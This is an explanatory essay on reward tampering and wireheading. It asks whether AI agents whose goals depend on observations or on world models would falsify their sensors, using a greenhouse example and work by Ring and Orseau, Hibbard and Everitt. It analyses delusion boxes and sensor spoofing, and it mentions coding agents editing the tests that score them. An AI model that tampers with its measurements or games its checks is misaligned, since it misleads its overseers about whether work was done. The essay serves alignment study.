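# Reward and world-state goals: would an AI agent without a reward signal tamper with its own sensors?

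## Rewards, goals and the signals an agent reads

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what it does. A program, called the agent, acts in some setting, and a number, called the reward signal, records how well it is doing. Over many rounds of training, the agent comes to act in ways that score higher. Developers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and they now apply it to the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

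The score is only a proxy for the task, so an agent might raise the score without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the file that stores the score. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading in some older writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable enough reward maximiser would favour tampering. Such a system could reason about the consequences of its actions instead of repeating whatever was rewarded in the past, and it could get far more reward by controlling the reward than by doing any task.

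An agent that has a goal about the world and receives no reward can learn whether its goal is met only through sensors, files or electrical signals, and it could alter those. A common view is that it would have no motive to do so, because only agents that work for a reward would. Whether that view is right depends on the agent, and partly on what one means by "reward", "goal" and "tampering".

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard set-up as a loop. At each time step *t*, the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment, S*ₜ*, and picks an action, A*ₜ*. One step later it receives a numerical reward, R*ₜ*₊₁, and a new state, S*ₜ*₊₁. In the simplest case, the agent aims to maximize the expected sum of future rewards. In one of their examples, the agent controls a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes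 a useful chemical. The actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, the states are mostly sensor readings, and the reward might be a measure of how fast the chemical accumulates.

The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's sensing hardware and the computation of its reward, even if the chip that does the computing sits inside the robot. Because the reward computation defines the task, the chapter stipulates that it must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". In a real machine, though, that computation is a program running on a computer, and the agent's actions affect its environment, so the agent may still be able to influence the computation without having absolute control over it.

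*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number that reaches the agent. Textbook theory assumes that the two are the same.

A hypothetical controller, used as an example throughout, must keep a greenhouse bed moist. It cannot perceive the soil directly, so it reads an electrical probe, which passes a small current between two metal contacts in the soil and outputs "moist" when the current flows easily.

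### Three things called reward

In ordinary training, reward is a number used to change the agent's parameters, the numerical settings that determine how a neural network responds to its inputs. Ringer explains in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that the network acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores the actions, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the better actions more likely. The number goes to the training procedure, and the network never receives it. Ringer compares this to breeding dogs. If you tell a hundred dogs to sit and breed from the ones that do, you eventually get a dog that sits on command, even though no dog ever got a biscuit. The parameters stay fixed at run time, the period after training when people use the system.

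As a commenter on Ringer's post points out, a designer can also give the model its reward as an input, and this makes a visible difference to its behavior. Suppose a network learns to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, a network with no inputs will keep pulling the left one. A network that has a memory, was trained on many such swaps and receives its past rewards as input can change levers after a few failures, even though its parameters are frozen.

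Reward can also be the quantity that the agent's planning tries to maximise. The textbook comes close to this view with its "reward hypothesis", the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that training with rewards generally produces agents of this kind. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent could satisfy it without explicitly representing reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx traces the problem to standard theory, which uses the same number to update the agent's estimates of value and as the quantity to be optimised. On this account, the two roles are separate in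 animals, and reward signals such as the one from eating calories serve as evidence about a deeper quantity that the mind estimates and pursues.

The statement that an agent "has no reward signal" can mean three things. It can mean that no reward ever shaped the agent's parameters, which is true of a planner whose designers wrote its goal by hand and of a language model trained only to predict text. It can mean that no reward arrives at run time, which is true of most networks that developers trained with rewards and then froze. During a chess match, for example, AlphaZero still searches for moves that lead to a win, but it scores the simulated positions itself and receives no reward from outside. Or it can mean that the agent does not aim at reward when it plans, which Turner expects of most trained agents, even while they are still being trained and receiving rewards.

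An argument should not assume that a system's choices have nothing to do with reward just because the system receives none at run time. Training may have left it choosing whatever a grader would score well.

### What a goal depends on

An agent with no reward in any of these senses still needs a way to rank its possible actions. In theoretical work, this is usually a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or history, and the agent tries to make that number large. Whether the agent has an incentive to tamper with its sensors depends on what the function takes as input.

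A world-state goal is met when the world is in a certain state, whatever the agent observes. In the greenhouse, the goal would be moist soil. If the probe breaks or someone throws it away, the goal is still met as long as the soil is moist.

An observation-based goal depends directly on the agent's inputs, which may or may not include a reward. For example, a controller that works to keep the probe's reading at "moist" has an observation-based goal, even though nobody designed that reading as a reward.

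A model-based goal depends on the agent's internal model of the world, which the agent infers from its inputs. Here the controller combines the reading with whatever else it has, such as a record of its own past actions, arrives at a probability that the soil is moist, and ranks outcomes by that probability. Everitt and colleagues call a summary of this sort a belief state. It can take the form of a probability distribution over the states the agent cannot see. (The phrase "model-based" has another use in reinforcement learning, for agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. An agent can be model-based in that sense and have an observation-based goal, if what it predicts and tries to improve is its own future readings.)

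If *s* is the state of the world, *o* an observation and *b* a belief state, the three utility functions are U(*s*), U(*o*₁, …, *oₜ*) and U(*bₜ*). A computer can evaluate only the last two directly, because a program cannot take the world itself as input. A designer who wants U(*s*) therefore has to build something that works from readings or from a model. Saying that an agent's goal "concerns the world" specifies what would count as success, but not what the machine computes.

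### Where the channel can be altered

The measurement channel is everything between a fact in the world and the agent's record of it, including the sensor, wire, file, software and perhaps a gardener's written report. An agent could interfere with the channel at several points.

Of the signals an agent reads, its sensor readings are the closest to the facts. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. They also build a small grid world in which the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in a goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, which then moves with the agent like a picture taped to the lens. Theorists also imagine an extreme case, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite all of its inputs.

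The sensor's reading then travels along a wire or is stored in a file. At this stage, the recorded value can differ from the reading even when the sensor is working perfectly.

An agent might also change the code of the program that evaluates the record, or leave the code alone and overwrite its output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Gao, in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, treats these as separate cases and uses "wireheading" only for direct interference with the signal that goes into the learning algorithm. The usual biological parallel is a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and forgot to eat.

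Many evaluators are trained on human judgements, and an agent might influence the feedback used to train them. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which permanently sets its rewards to the maximum.

Very few items on this list require a reward. If no reward number reaches a learning algorithm, the agent still has the sensor, the wire and the file. It also has an evaluator if it has a program that computes whether its goal is met.

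### Tampering, repair and gaming

An agent can change a measurement channel without tampering with it. For example, a controller that wipes corrosion off the probe changes the probe's readings in a way its owner would want. Everitt and colleagues allow for such cases with an "intended range of variation". The relationship between the task-relevant facts and the evaluator's input can shift considerably in normal use, as it does whenever a robot turns its head. Tampering with the input means pushing that relationship outside the range the designer intended.

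They define the relationship loosely by what would happen to the input if someone intervened on the fact. For the soil probe, a workable test is to dry out the soil and see whether the reading changes. It does if the probe is clean, but not if a strip of metal joins the contacts, because the current then flows through the metal however wet or dry the soil is. The test has to concern the facts relevant to the task rather than the state of the world as a whole, because a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it.

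From here on, measurement tampering has the slightly narrower meaning of changing the channel so that it reports success whether or not the fact is true. Smashing the probe so that it always reads "dry" would also fall outside the intended range, but it would not be measurement tampering, because "dry" is not a report of success. Both definitions depend on someone knowing what the channel was for, which designers do not always write down.

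Tampering also differs from gaming a badly written goal, where the agent really changes the world but not as the designers intended. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. The agent really hit the targets and the score counted them correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to score. Gao writes that an agent that games a goal cares about the real world "in the wrong way", while one that tampers does not care about it.

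The distinction between tampering and achieving a badly chosen goal can be less clear than this suggests. Suppose the controller pours a cup of water next to the probe and leaves the rest of the bed dry. If the designer wrote the goal as "the soil at the probe is moist", the controller has achieved a badly chosen goal without tampering. If the goal is that the whole bed is moist, pouring the water counts as tampering, because the reading no longer reflects the state of the whole bed.

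### Incentive, ability and disposition

Whether an agent "would tamper" can mean three things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

An agent has an incentive to tamper if tampering would serve its goal better than the alternatives. One can often work this out from the goal and the situation without running the agent, as Everitt and colleagues do with causal diagrams.

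An agent's ability to tamper depends on its access and skill. A greenhouse controller that can only open and close a valve cannot touch the probe's contacts, whatever its goal. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that current reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Coding agents have since modified the tests that score their work, so that assessment is already out of date.

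Disposition is what the agent reliably does when it has the chance. It need not follow from the other two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes an argument about incentive when it claims that the optimal policy for a reward maximiser includes tampering. Turner's objection is largely about disposition. An agent whose training reinforced putting rubbish in the bin may understand that pressing a button would produce reward and still have no tendency to press it. Conversely, an agent might keep tampering out of something like habit, because it led to reward in training, long after it has stopped serving any of the agent's goals.

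### The greenhouse in numbers

The controller in the example has two actions. It can water the bed, which makes both the soil and the reading moist with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves both dry. Or it can bridge the probe's contacts with a piece of metal. The reading is then certain to be "moist", but the soil has only a 0.1 probability of being moist.

| Action | Probability that the probe reads "moist" | Probability that the soil is moist |
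|---|---|---|
| Water the bed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bridge the contacts | 1 | 0.1 |

Costs play no part: water is free, and so is the metal.

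## Goals computed from sensor readings

If the greenhouse controller's goal is for the probe to read "moist", it does better by bridging the probe's contacts than by watering, whether or not it receives a reward. This is because its goal depends only on its inputs, and it can set those inputs directly. So it makes sense to ask whether an agent's goal depends only on its inputs before asking about rewards.

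*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses the general case for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner, and varies what the agent tries to maximise.

### Histories, horizons and the box

In their set-up, the agent and its environment take turns. A history, *h*, lists every observation and action so far: *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *oₜ*, *aₜ*. The agent does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have produced the observations in *h* in response to the agent's actions, and gives each program a prior probability, ρ.

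The utility function, *u*(*h*), takes the whole history as input. The horizon function, *w*(*t*, *k*), weights the utility at a later step *k* when the agent decides at step *t*. The agent multiplies the two at each future step, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest expected total.

The delusion box is a function *d* that takes the observation the environment sends and returns the observation the agent receives. At first *d* changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. The agent has to learn this by exploring.

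Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility *u*(*h*) | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next *m* steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations pass a test, otherwise 0 | All of them, each worth half the one before | Yes |
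| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next input correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior probability of the environments that still fit *h* | Only the one *m* steps ahead | Not consistently |

### The agent that receives rewards

The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observation, so the agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Only doubt about whether the box exists might stop it from doing so.

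Let *P* be the probability it gives to there being a box, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Trying the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it does not, so trying it is worth at least *P*. For honest work, Ring and Orseau make a generous assumption: it earns *r* if there is a box and the full 1 if there is none. Honest work is then worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The box is certain to be the better choice once

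*P* > *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The assumption favors honest work, so the agent will switch by this point at the latest. For example, if honest work earned 0.6 whether or not a box existed, the agent would switch once *P* passed 0.6.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on software versions of these agents, includes a small demonstration in which a reward-maximising agent searches a grid for a dispenser that usually gives a reward of 100. One tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly ten quadrillion. The agent searched normally until this tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to the tile instead.

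### The agent that receives none

The goal-seeking agent gets no reward. Instead, its designer gives it a test, *g*(*o*₁, …, *oₜ*), which it applies to its own observations and can pass at most once. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will also use the box, though many people would say it pursues a goal instead of a reward and would expect it to leave its sensors alone.

Let *k* be the length of the shortest string of observations that passes the test, and *l* the number of steps it would take to pass honestly. Success after *n* steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ to this agent, because each step of delay halves the value. If there is a box, the agent can program it to output the shortest passing string, so trying the box is worth at least *P* × 2⁻ᵏ. Honest work is worth at most 2⁻ˡ, even if it never fails. The box is the better choice once

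*P* × 2⁻ᵏ > 2⁻ˡ, or *P* > 2ᵏ⁻ˡ.

If three observations are enough to pass the test and the honest route takes ten steps, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, which is about 0.008.

The two agents weigh time differently, so the thresholds of 0.71 and 0.008 don't show that goal-seekers are generally more prone to tampering than reward-seekers. The goal-seeker loses half the value of success with every step, so saving seven steps makes success 128 times as valuable, and a shortcut is worth trying even if it has only a 1 in 128 chance of working. A goal-seeker that did not mind delay would have no reason to use the box, because honest work is certain to succeed and the box works only with probability *P*. Conversely, suppose a reward agent also halved the value of each later step, and could honestly earn a single reward of 1 after ten steps. It would use the box once *P* passed about 0.002, if not sooner, because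 the box could deliver a reward on the first step.

The comparison shows that an agent without a reward signal still has an incentive to tamper with its input, but with a different part of it. The reward agent needs to falsify only its reward and can still observe everything else accurately, whereas the goal-seeker has to replace its observations, which, as Ring and Orseau point out, blinds it to the world.

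In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019), Majha, Sarkar and Zagami use causal diagrams to reach a similar conclusion. An agent gains by altering what it sees if a function inside it computes the score from what it sees, but not if the reward reaches it separately. They simulated agents with such an internal function on small grids, where one tile made the agent appear to be surrounded by gold wherever it went. Agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently went to that tile. Because the agents knew the layout of the grid from the start, except for the dispenser's location, these runs are better evidence about how such agents plan than about whether they would discover a way to tamper.

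The goal-seeking agent's goal was to pass a test on its observations, and Ring and Orseau remark that from the agent's perspective it is "just doing its job". Someone who thinks that only reward-seekers tamper could therefore reply that this agent never had a goal about the world, and in a sense that is correct. But a designer who wants moist soil may well write a test on the sensor readings and still describe the result as an agent whose goal is moist soil.

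*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions over histories, partly because a reward maximiser would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. This gives designers more utility functions to choose from, but they still have to choose one. The class includes tests on observations like *g*, so an agent with no reward signal can still have a strong incentive to use a delusion box.

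### Back to the greenhouse

In the greenhouse, a strip of metal serves as the delusion box. For a controller whose goal is a "moist" reading, bridging the contacts with the strip scores 1.0 and watering scores 0.9. A maximiser chooses the higher score however small the difference, so this controller bridges the contacts.

Suppose the controller is unsure whether the metal will conduct, and gives this probability *p*. If the metal doesn't conduct, the probe goes on reading the unwatered soil, which has a 0.1 chance of being moist. Bridging the contacts then produces a "moist" reading with probability *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). This is above 0.9 when *p* is above 8/9, so the controller will bridge the contacts if it is more than about 89 per cent sure that the metal will conduct.

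A designer could try to fix this with a stricter test, such as requiring "moist" readings over a whole day. A longer test raises *k* in the goal-seeker's formula. If *k* reaches *l*, the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so the box's advantage in speed no longer matters. However, the formula assumes that honest work always succeeds, and watering fails one time in ten. The agent prefers bridging in the greenhouse because it is more reliable than watering. A longer test may even increase that advantage, since a bridged probe will read "moist" all day while the soil has many more chances to dry out.

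A second probe would help if the controller could not reach it, though the goal would still be a function of readings. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* argues that, even setting wireheading aside, grading a capable, farsighted agent only on what it currently sees may not produce the behavior we want. The controller that waters only the soil around its probe is a simple example.

### Prediction and the dark room

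The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input, and it has no external task. It can program the box to output a predictable sequence, such as the same symbol forever, and then predict every input correctly. This is easier than learning to understand the world, which accurate prediction usually requires.

Ring and Orseau argue for this by counting the mistakes an agent needs to make to learn something. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, so learning that an environment with prior probability ρ is the true one takes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes. If the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million, and the environments that contain a box have a combined prior probability of one in a thousand, the agent needs about 20 mistakes to identify its exact environment but only about 10 to learn that it has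 a box. Once the agent thinks it more likely than not has a box, it starts using the box and stops learning about the rest of the world.

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a very similar problem with the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory of the brain. According to this theory, living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise means how improbable their sensory input is. Critics object that such a creature would find a dark, quiet room and never leave. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

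Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its input. In his account, the quantity to minimise is H(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of the sensations *s* given the model *m*, rather than H(*s*), which only measures how much the sensations vary. A dark room has a low H(*s*), but an animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find the room very surprising and will leave. Animals that live in caves, on this view, have models that predict darkness.

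Thornton worries that the reply makes the principle too easy to satisfy, because almost any behaviour reduces surprise relative to some model. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with several robot cameras at a football stadium, all of which minimise surprise. One models only the texture of neighbouring pixels, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which is the least surprising thing it can look at. Another has a model that includes the rules of football, and it flees when it sees a pink elephant on the pitch.

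Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the dark room problem is serious and that solutions based on predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Sun and Firestone (2020) add that people leave dark rooms for reasons other than useful exploration, such as to dance, ride rollercoasters or give to charity. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply by treating goals as predictions that the agent holds with high confidence and tries to fulfil through action. Some of these predictions are innate, such as those about the state of the agent's own body.

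Even if this reply works for animals, it does not carry over to the delusion box. A dark room provides only one kind of input, which the agent's model may not predict, while the box can provide whatever the model predicts, including signals of a full stomach or images of a busy street. Evolution limits this kind of sensory tampering in animals, because an animal that silenced its hunger without eating would starve. An engineered agent may not have gone through any comparable selection.

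Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answer the dark room problem differently in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that an agent minimising its long-term prediction error will take curious actions that lead it out of the room. Planning ahead is not enough by itself in Ring and Orseau's set-up, where the prediction-seeker also looks many steps ahead and still prefers the box. Curiosity is more promising, and it keeps Ring and Orseau's fourth agent out of the box.

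### Why the knowledge-seeker stays out

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the combined prior probability of all the environments that still fit its history. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents such an agent as fully autonomous, needing no teacher. The agent's utility is also a function of its inputs, but the box is of little use to it.

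This is because the agent programmed the box and already knows what it will show. Every environment with a box predicts that output equally well, so seeing it rules none of them out. With the same numbers as before, an agent that stays in the box can never bring ρ(*h*) below one in a thousand, while one that studies the real environment can bring it down towards one in a million. So an agent whose goal depends on its inputs can still have no lasting use for the box, provided that it cannot get high-scoring inputs by writing them itself.

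Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it may still try it. Their argument also concerns a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in, although its utility is still calculated as if it did not. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They offer "statements" and "arguments" more often than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. The two thresholds follow from the assumptions by simple algebra, but the assumption that a learning agent will explore enough to become confident that a box exists is weaker.

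Knowledge-seekers have a weakness of their own, which is that randomness can distract them from learning. Ring and Orseau model environments as deterministic programs, so an improbable observation always rules out some possible environments. In a world with real randomness, it may just be noise. *AIXIjs* describes a test in which agents started next to a tile that produced random observations. Two kinds of agent that seek improbable inputs, one with a utility similar in form to Ring and Orseau's, kept watching the tile and stopped exploring. They had not tampered with anything, but the tile gave them high-scoring inputs that taught them nothing.

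A third kind of agent ignored the tile and explored normally. Its utility is how much it reduces its uncertainty about which environment it is in, and noise does not reduce that uncertainty. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had shown that this agent does not treat noise as information. However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that estimating this kind of information gain takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to visual settings such as video games and robotics.

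Even a perfect knowledge-seeker would have no reason to keep the soil moist. It would soon have little left to learn from a bridged probe, but it might let the bed dry out to see what happened. Hibbard makes the general point that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, while designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with all sorts of goals. He proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment and compute utility from that model.

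## Goals computed from a model of the world

One argument seems to rule out Hibbard's proposal for any machine. The greenhouse controller has to build any model of the soil from the probe's readings, so it will do the same thing in two situations that produce the same signals. Whatever its designer intended, the controller must then in effect be pursuing signals, and faking a signal is often the easiest way to get it.

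In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function that refers to patterns in the environment, and commenters responded with versions of this argument. One asked how a machine could tell real utility from apparent utility when sensory data is all it has. Another argued that it makes no difference whether designers call the goal a reward or a utility function, because the machine has to compute some measure of success and the result determines what it does. On this view, any machine that can change the measure, and learns that doing so raises its value, will change it.

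The argument is right that an agent can be mistaken. If a metal plant label falls across the probe's contacts unnoticed, the controller will conclude that the soil is moist and stop watering. But the argument wrongly infers what the controller is trying to bring about from how it finds things out. If indirect contact made it impossible to pursue moist soil, it would also be impossible to pursue a "moist" reading, because a program reaches its own stored readings only through wiring and memory chips that can fail.

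### Needing a reading and wanting it

The controller has to choose between watering the bed and bridging the contacts before it can observe the results, so it predicts both the soil's state and the probe's reading from a model. Its designer can make it rank the actions by either prediction. If it ranks them by the predicted reading, it bridges the contacts, as before. If it ranks them by the predicted state of the soil, watering scores 0.9 and bridging scores 0.1, so it waters. To do this, it needs a model that includes the probe and how a metal strip affects it, but it doesn't need direct access to the soil.

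Even if the controller were really pursuing a high later estimate that the soil is moist, bridging the contacts would not help, as long as it remembers what it did. After bridging them, it expects to read "moist" whatever the soil is like, so the reading is no evidence and its estimate stays at 0.1. After watering, it has a 0.9 chance of reading "moist" and becoming certain that the soil is moist, and a 0.1 chance of reading "dry" and becoming certain that it is not, so its average later estimate is 0.9. By a general rule of probability, the average of the beliefs an agent expects to reach after an action equals its present belief about the result of that action, so an agent that updates correctly cannot expect to make itself more confident by interfering with its evidence.

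This works only if the controller keeps track of its own actions. Suppose its model used only the readings and had learned from long normal use that "moist" goes with moist soil. A "moist" reading from a bridged probe would then raise its estimate to 1, so a controller that tried to maximise this estimate would bridge the contacts. Hibbard therefore makes utility depend on actions as well as observations, and calls this a critical difference from agents whose utility depends on observations alone.

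A controller with a goal about the soil still has a use for the probe. Suppose it can water twice, but a second watering ruins a bed that is already moist. With a working probe, it can water once, read the result, and water again only if the soil is dry. This succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If the probe is bridged, its reading no longer depends on the soil, so the controller does best to water only once, which succeeds with probability 0.9. A working probe therefore raises its probability of success by 0.09.

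*Agents over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that interacts with the world only through a computer. Its utility function counts the paperclips in the environment. Observations change the agent's internal state, and therefore its decisions, but they add nothing to the count. A real agent could not compute many of the functions in this example and would have to approximate them.

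### From history to model to utility

Hibbard arrived at his proposal partly by introspection. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged them reasonably happy, using a mental model he had inferred from observations. He would want to avoid any delusion that made this model less accurate. Films also give him false observations, but he uses those to update a model of a make-believe world.

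An agent built this way first infers a model of its environment. Let *h* be the history of its actions and observations, and let *q* be a program that might describe the environment, possibly using random choices. The agent picks the program

λ(*h*) = argmax over *q* of P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|).

Here P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the observations in *h* given the agent's actions, and |*q*| is the length of the program. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor favours short programs. A program that makes the history twice as probable as another but is two bits longer has half the product, because the extra length divides its prior probability by four.

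The agent then computes utility from the internal states of the program it picked. If *z* is a possible history of those states, the utility is

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over all *z*.

The agent works out how probable each hidden history is, given everything it has done and seen, and averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. In the greenhouse, if *u*_q is 1 when the soil is moist and 0 when it is dry, this average is the probability that the soil is moist.

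The agent has no model at the start, so Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that makes it learn about its environment. After training for long enough, the agent switches to the model-based utility function.

### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. They change at every step according to three rules:

- *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true at the previous step, and otherwise false. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.
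- *r* takes the previous value of *s*.
- *v* takes the previous value of *r*.

The agent normally sees *s* and *v* but never *r*. It also has a switch that works as a delusion box, replacing both observations with values the agent chooses. Its actions don't affect any of the three variables. At each step it outputs "true" or "false", and it scores 1 if this matches *r* and 0 otherwise.

During training, the agent has to discover that *r* exists. Its observations usually repeat every seven steps, but two true-or-false observations have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps. The agent also finds that if it overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes as if it had never been interrupted, so the position in the cycle must be stored somewhere other than the observations. Hibbard wrote a short program to check 1,458 combinations of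 simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern.

The greenhouse controller could collect similar evidence. If it lays the strip across the contacts for a minute and then removes it, the reading returns to what it would have been without the strip. This counts against a model in which the strip moistens the soil, because the added water would have had to disappear.

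The designer describes the target as "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out *r* in the learned model. The formula for *u*(*h*) then gives the probability that the agent's output matches *r*. An agent with no information scores 0.5 on average. To do better, it has to see *s* and *v* so that it can be more certain about *r*. The agent predicts that overwriting them would lower its future scores, so it leaves the switch alone.

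*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) restates the proof and puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it watches and 0.5 if it does not. The rules of the example give slightly different figures. Because *r* always equals the previous value of *s*, an agent that keeps watching can infer *r* with certainty. Random flips are rare, so an agent that overwrites its observations loses little accuracy at first, but its errors build up.

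| Steps in a row spent overwriting the observations | Probability that the next output is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 0.50 |

Even one step costs the agent something and gains it nothing, so Hibbard's conclusion still holds.

In Hibbard's second example, tampering lowers the agent's score even though the agent can see its target and could fake the reading. The agent has to predict a variable, *s*, that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. It can predict *s* with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its observations, its score falls to 0.5.

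Suppose the designer had required the agent's output to match its next observation instead of *s*. The agent could overwrite each observation with its own output and score 1 every time, so it would use the switch. Both versions have the same environment and sensor, and neither has a reward signal. The agent tampers only in the second version because its goal there refers to the observation rather than to *s*.

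### How far the result extends

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that is more general, though it covers only agents that take a single action. They divide each state of the world into a part that describes any corruption of the agent's signals and an inner state, *š*, that contains everything else. If utility depends only on the inner state, the expected utility of an action *a* is

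V(*a*) = Σ B(*š* | *a*) × *u*(*š*), summed over all *š*,

where B(*š* | *a*) is the agent's probability that the action leads to *š*. The corruption has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by causing it. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard considers his utility functions different in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

The proof shows that tampering has no benefit for such an agent. In Hibbard's examples, tampering also harms the agent, because it loses information it needs later. This harm can disappear in a deterministic environment where, as Hibbard points out, an agent with an accurate model no longer gains anything from further observation. He later answered in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random, so agents will always need to keep observing.

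An agent can stop needing a sensor for more ordinary reasons, though, such as having a better one or having nearly finished its task. A greenhouse controller in this position would have no reason to fake the probe's reading or to look after the probe, and it might take the probe apart if it had a use for the metal.

The agent also needs a good model. Hibbard notes that no known algorithm finds the best program, so real agents would have to settle for approximations. The random flips in his first example might also happen to match the agent's own actions, and the agent could then learn a false rule. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard argues that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

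An error about a sensor can be harder to notice than a large error. If the controller does not know that metal conducts electricity, it might lay the strip across the contacts, get a reading of "moist", conclude that the strip has moistened the soil, and leave it there. It would have tampered with the probe by mistake while pursuing moist soil, and it would have recorded a success.

### Finding the goal in a learned model

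A designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal cannot refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. Chess doesn't need this step, because the designer can supply the whole model in advance. A model-based goal is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. The physical world falls between these two cases. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

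A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, and he assumes that algorithms will exist to do the matching. Heinisch calls recognising and describing the patterns we value "the really hard question". He considers a utility function strictly harder to specify than a reward, but also strictly safer.

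How much safer this approach is depends on which variable in the model the specification refers to. A good model of the greenhouse includes the probe as well as the soil, so "the probe reads moist" also describes a state of the modelled world. If the specification refers to that state, the controller bridges the probe's contacts because it calculates that doing so makes a "moist" reading more likely. It does this with an accurate model and no reward signal, and it computes utility exactly as Hibbard recommends.

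Everitt and Hutter construct a similar case, in which the utility function takes the state of the world as input but returns the reward that the agent would observe in that state, after any corruption. The agent therefore gets the most utility from states in which the observed reward is always at its maximum. They conclude that basing utility on states is no guarantee against wireheading.

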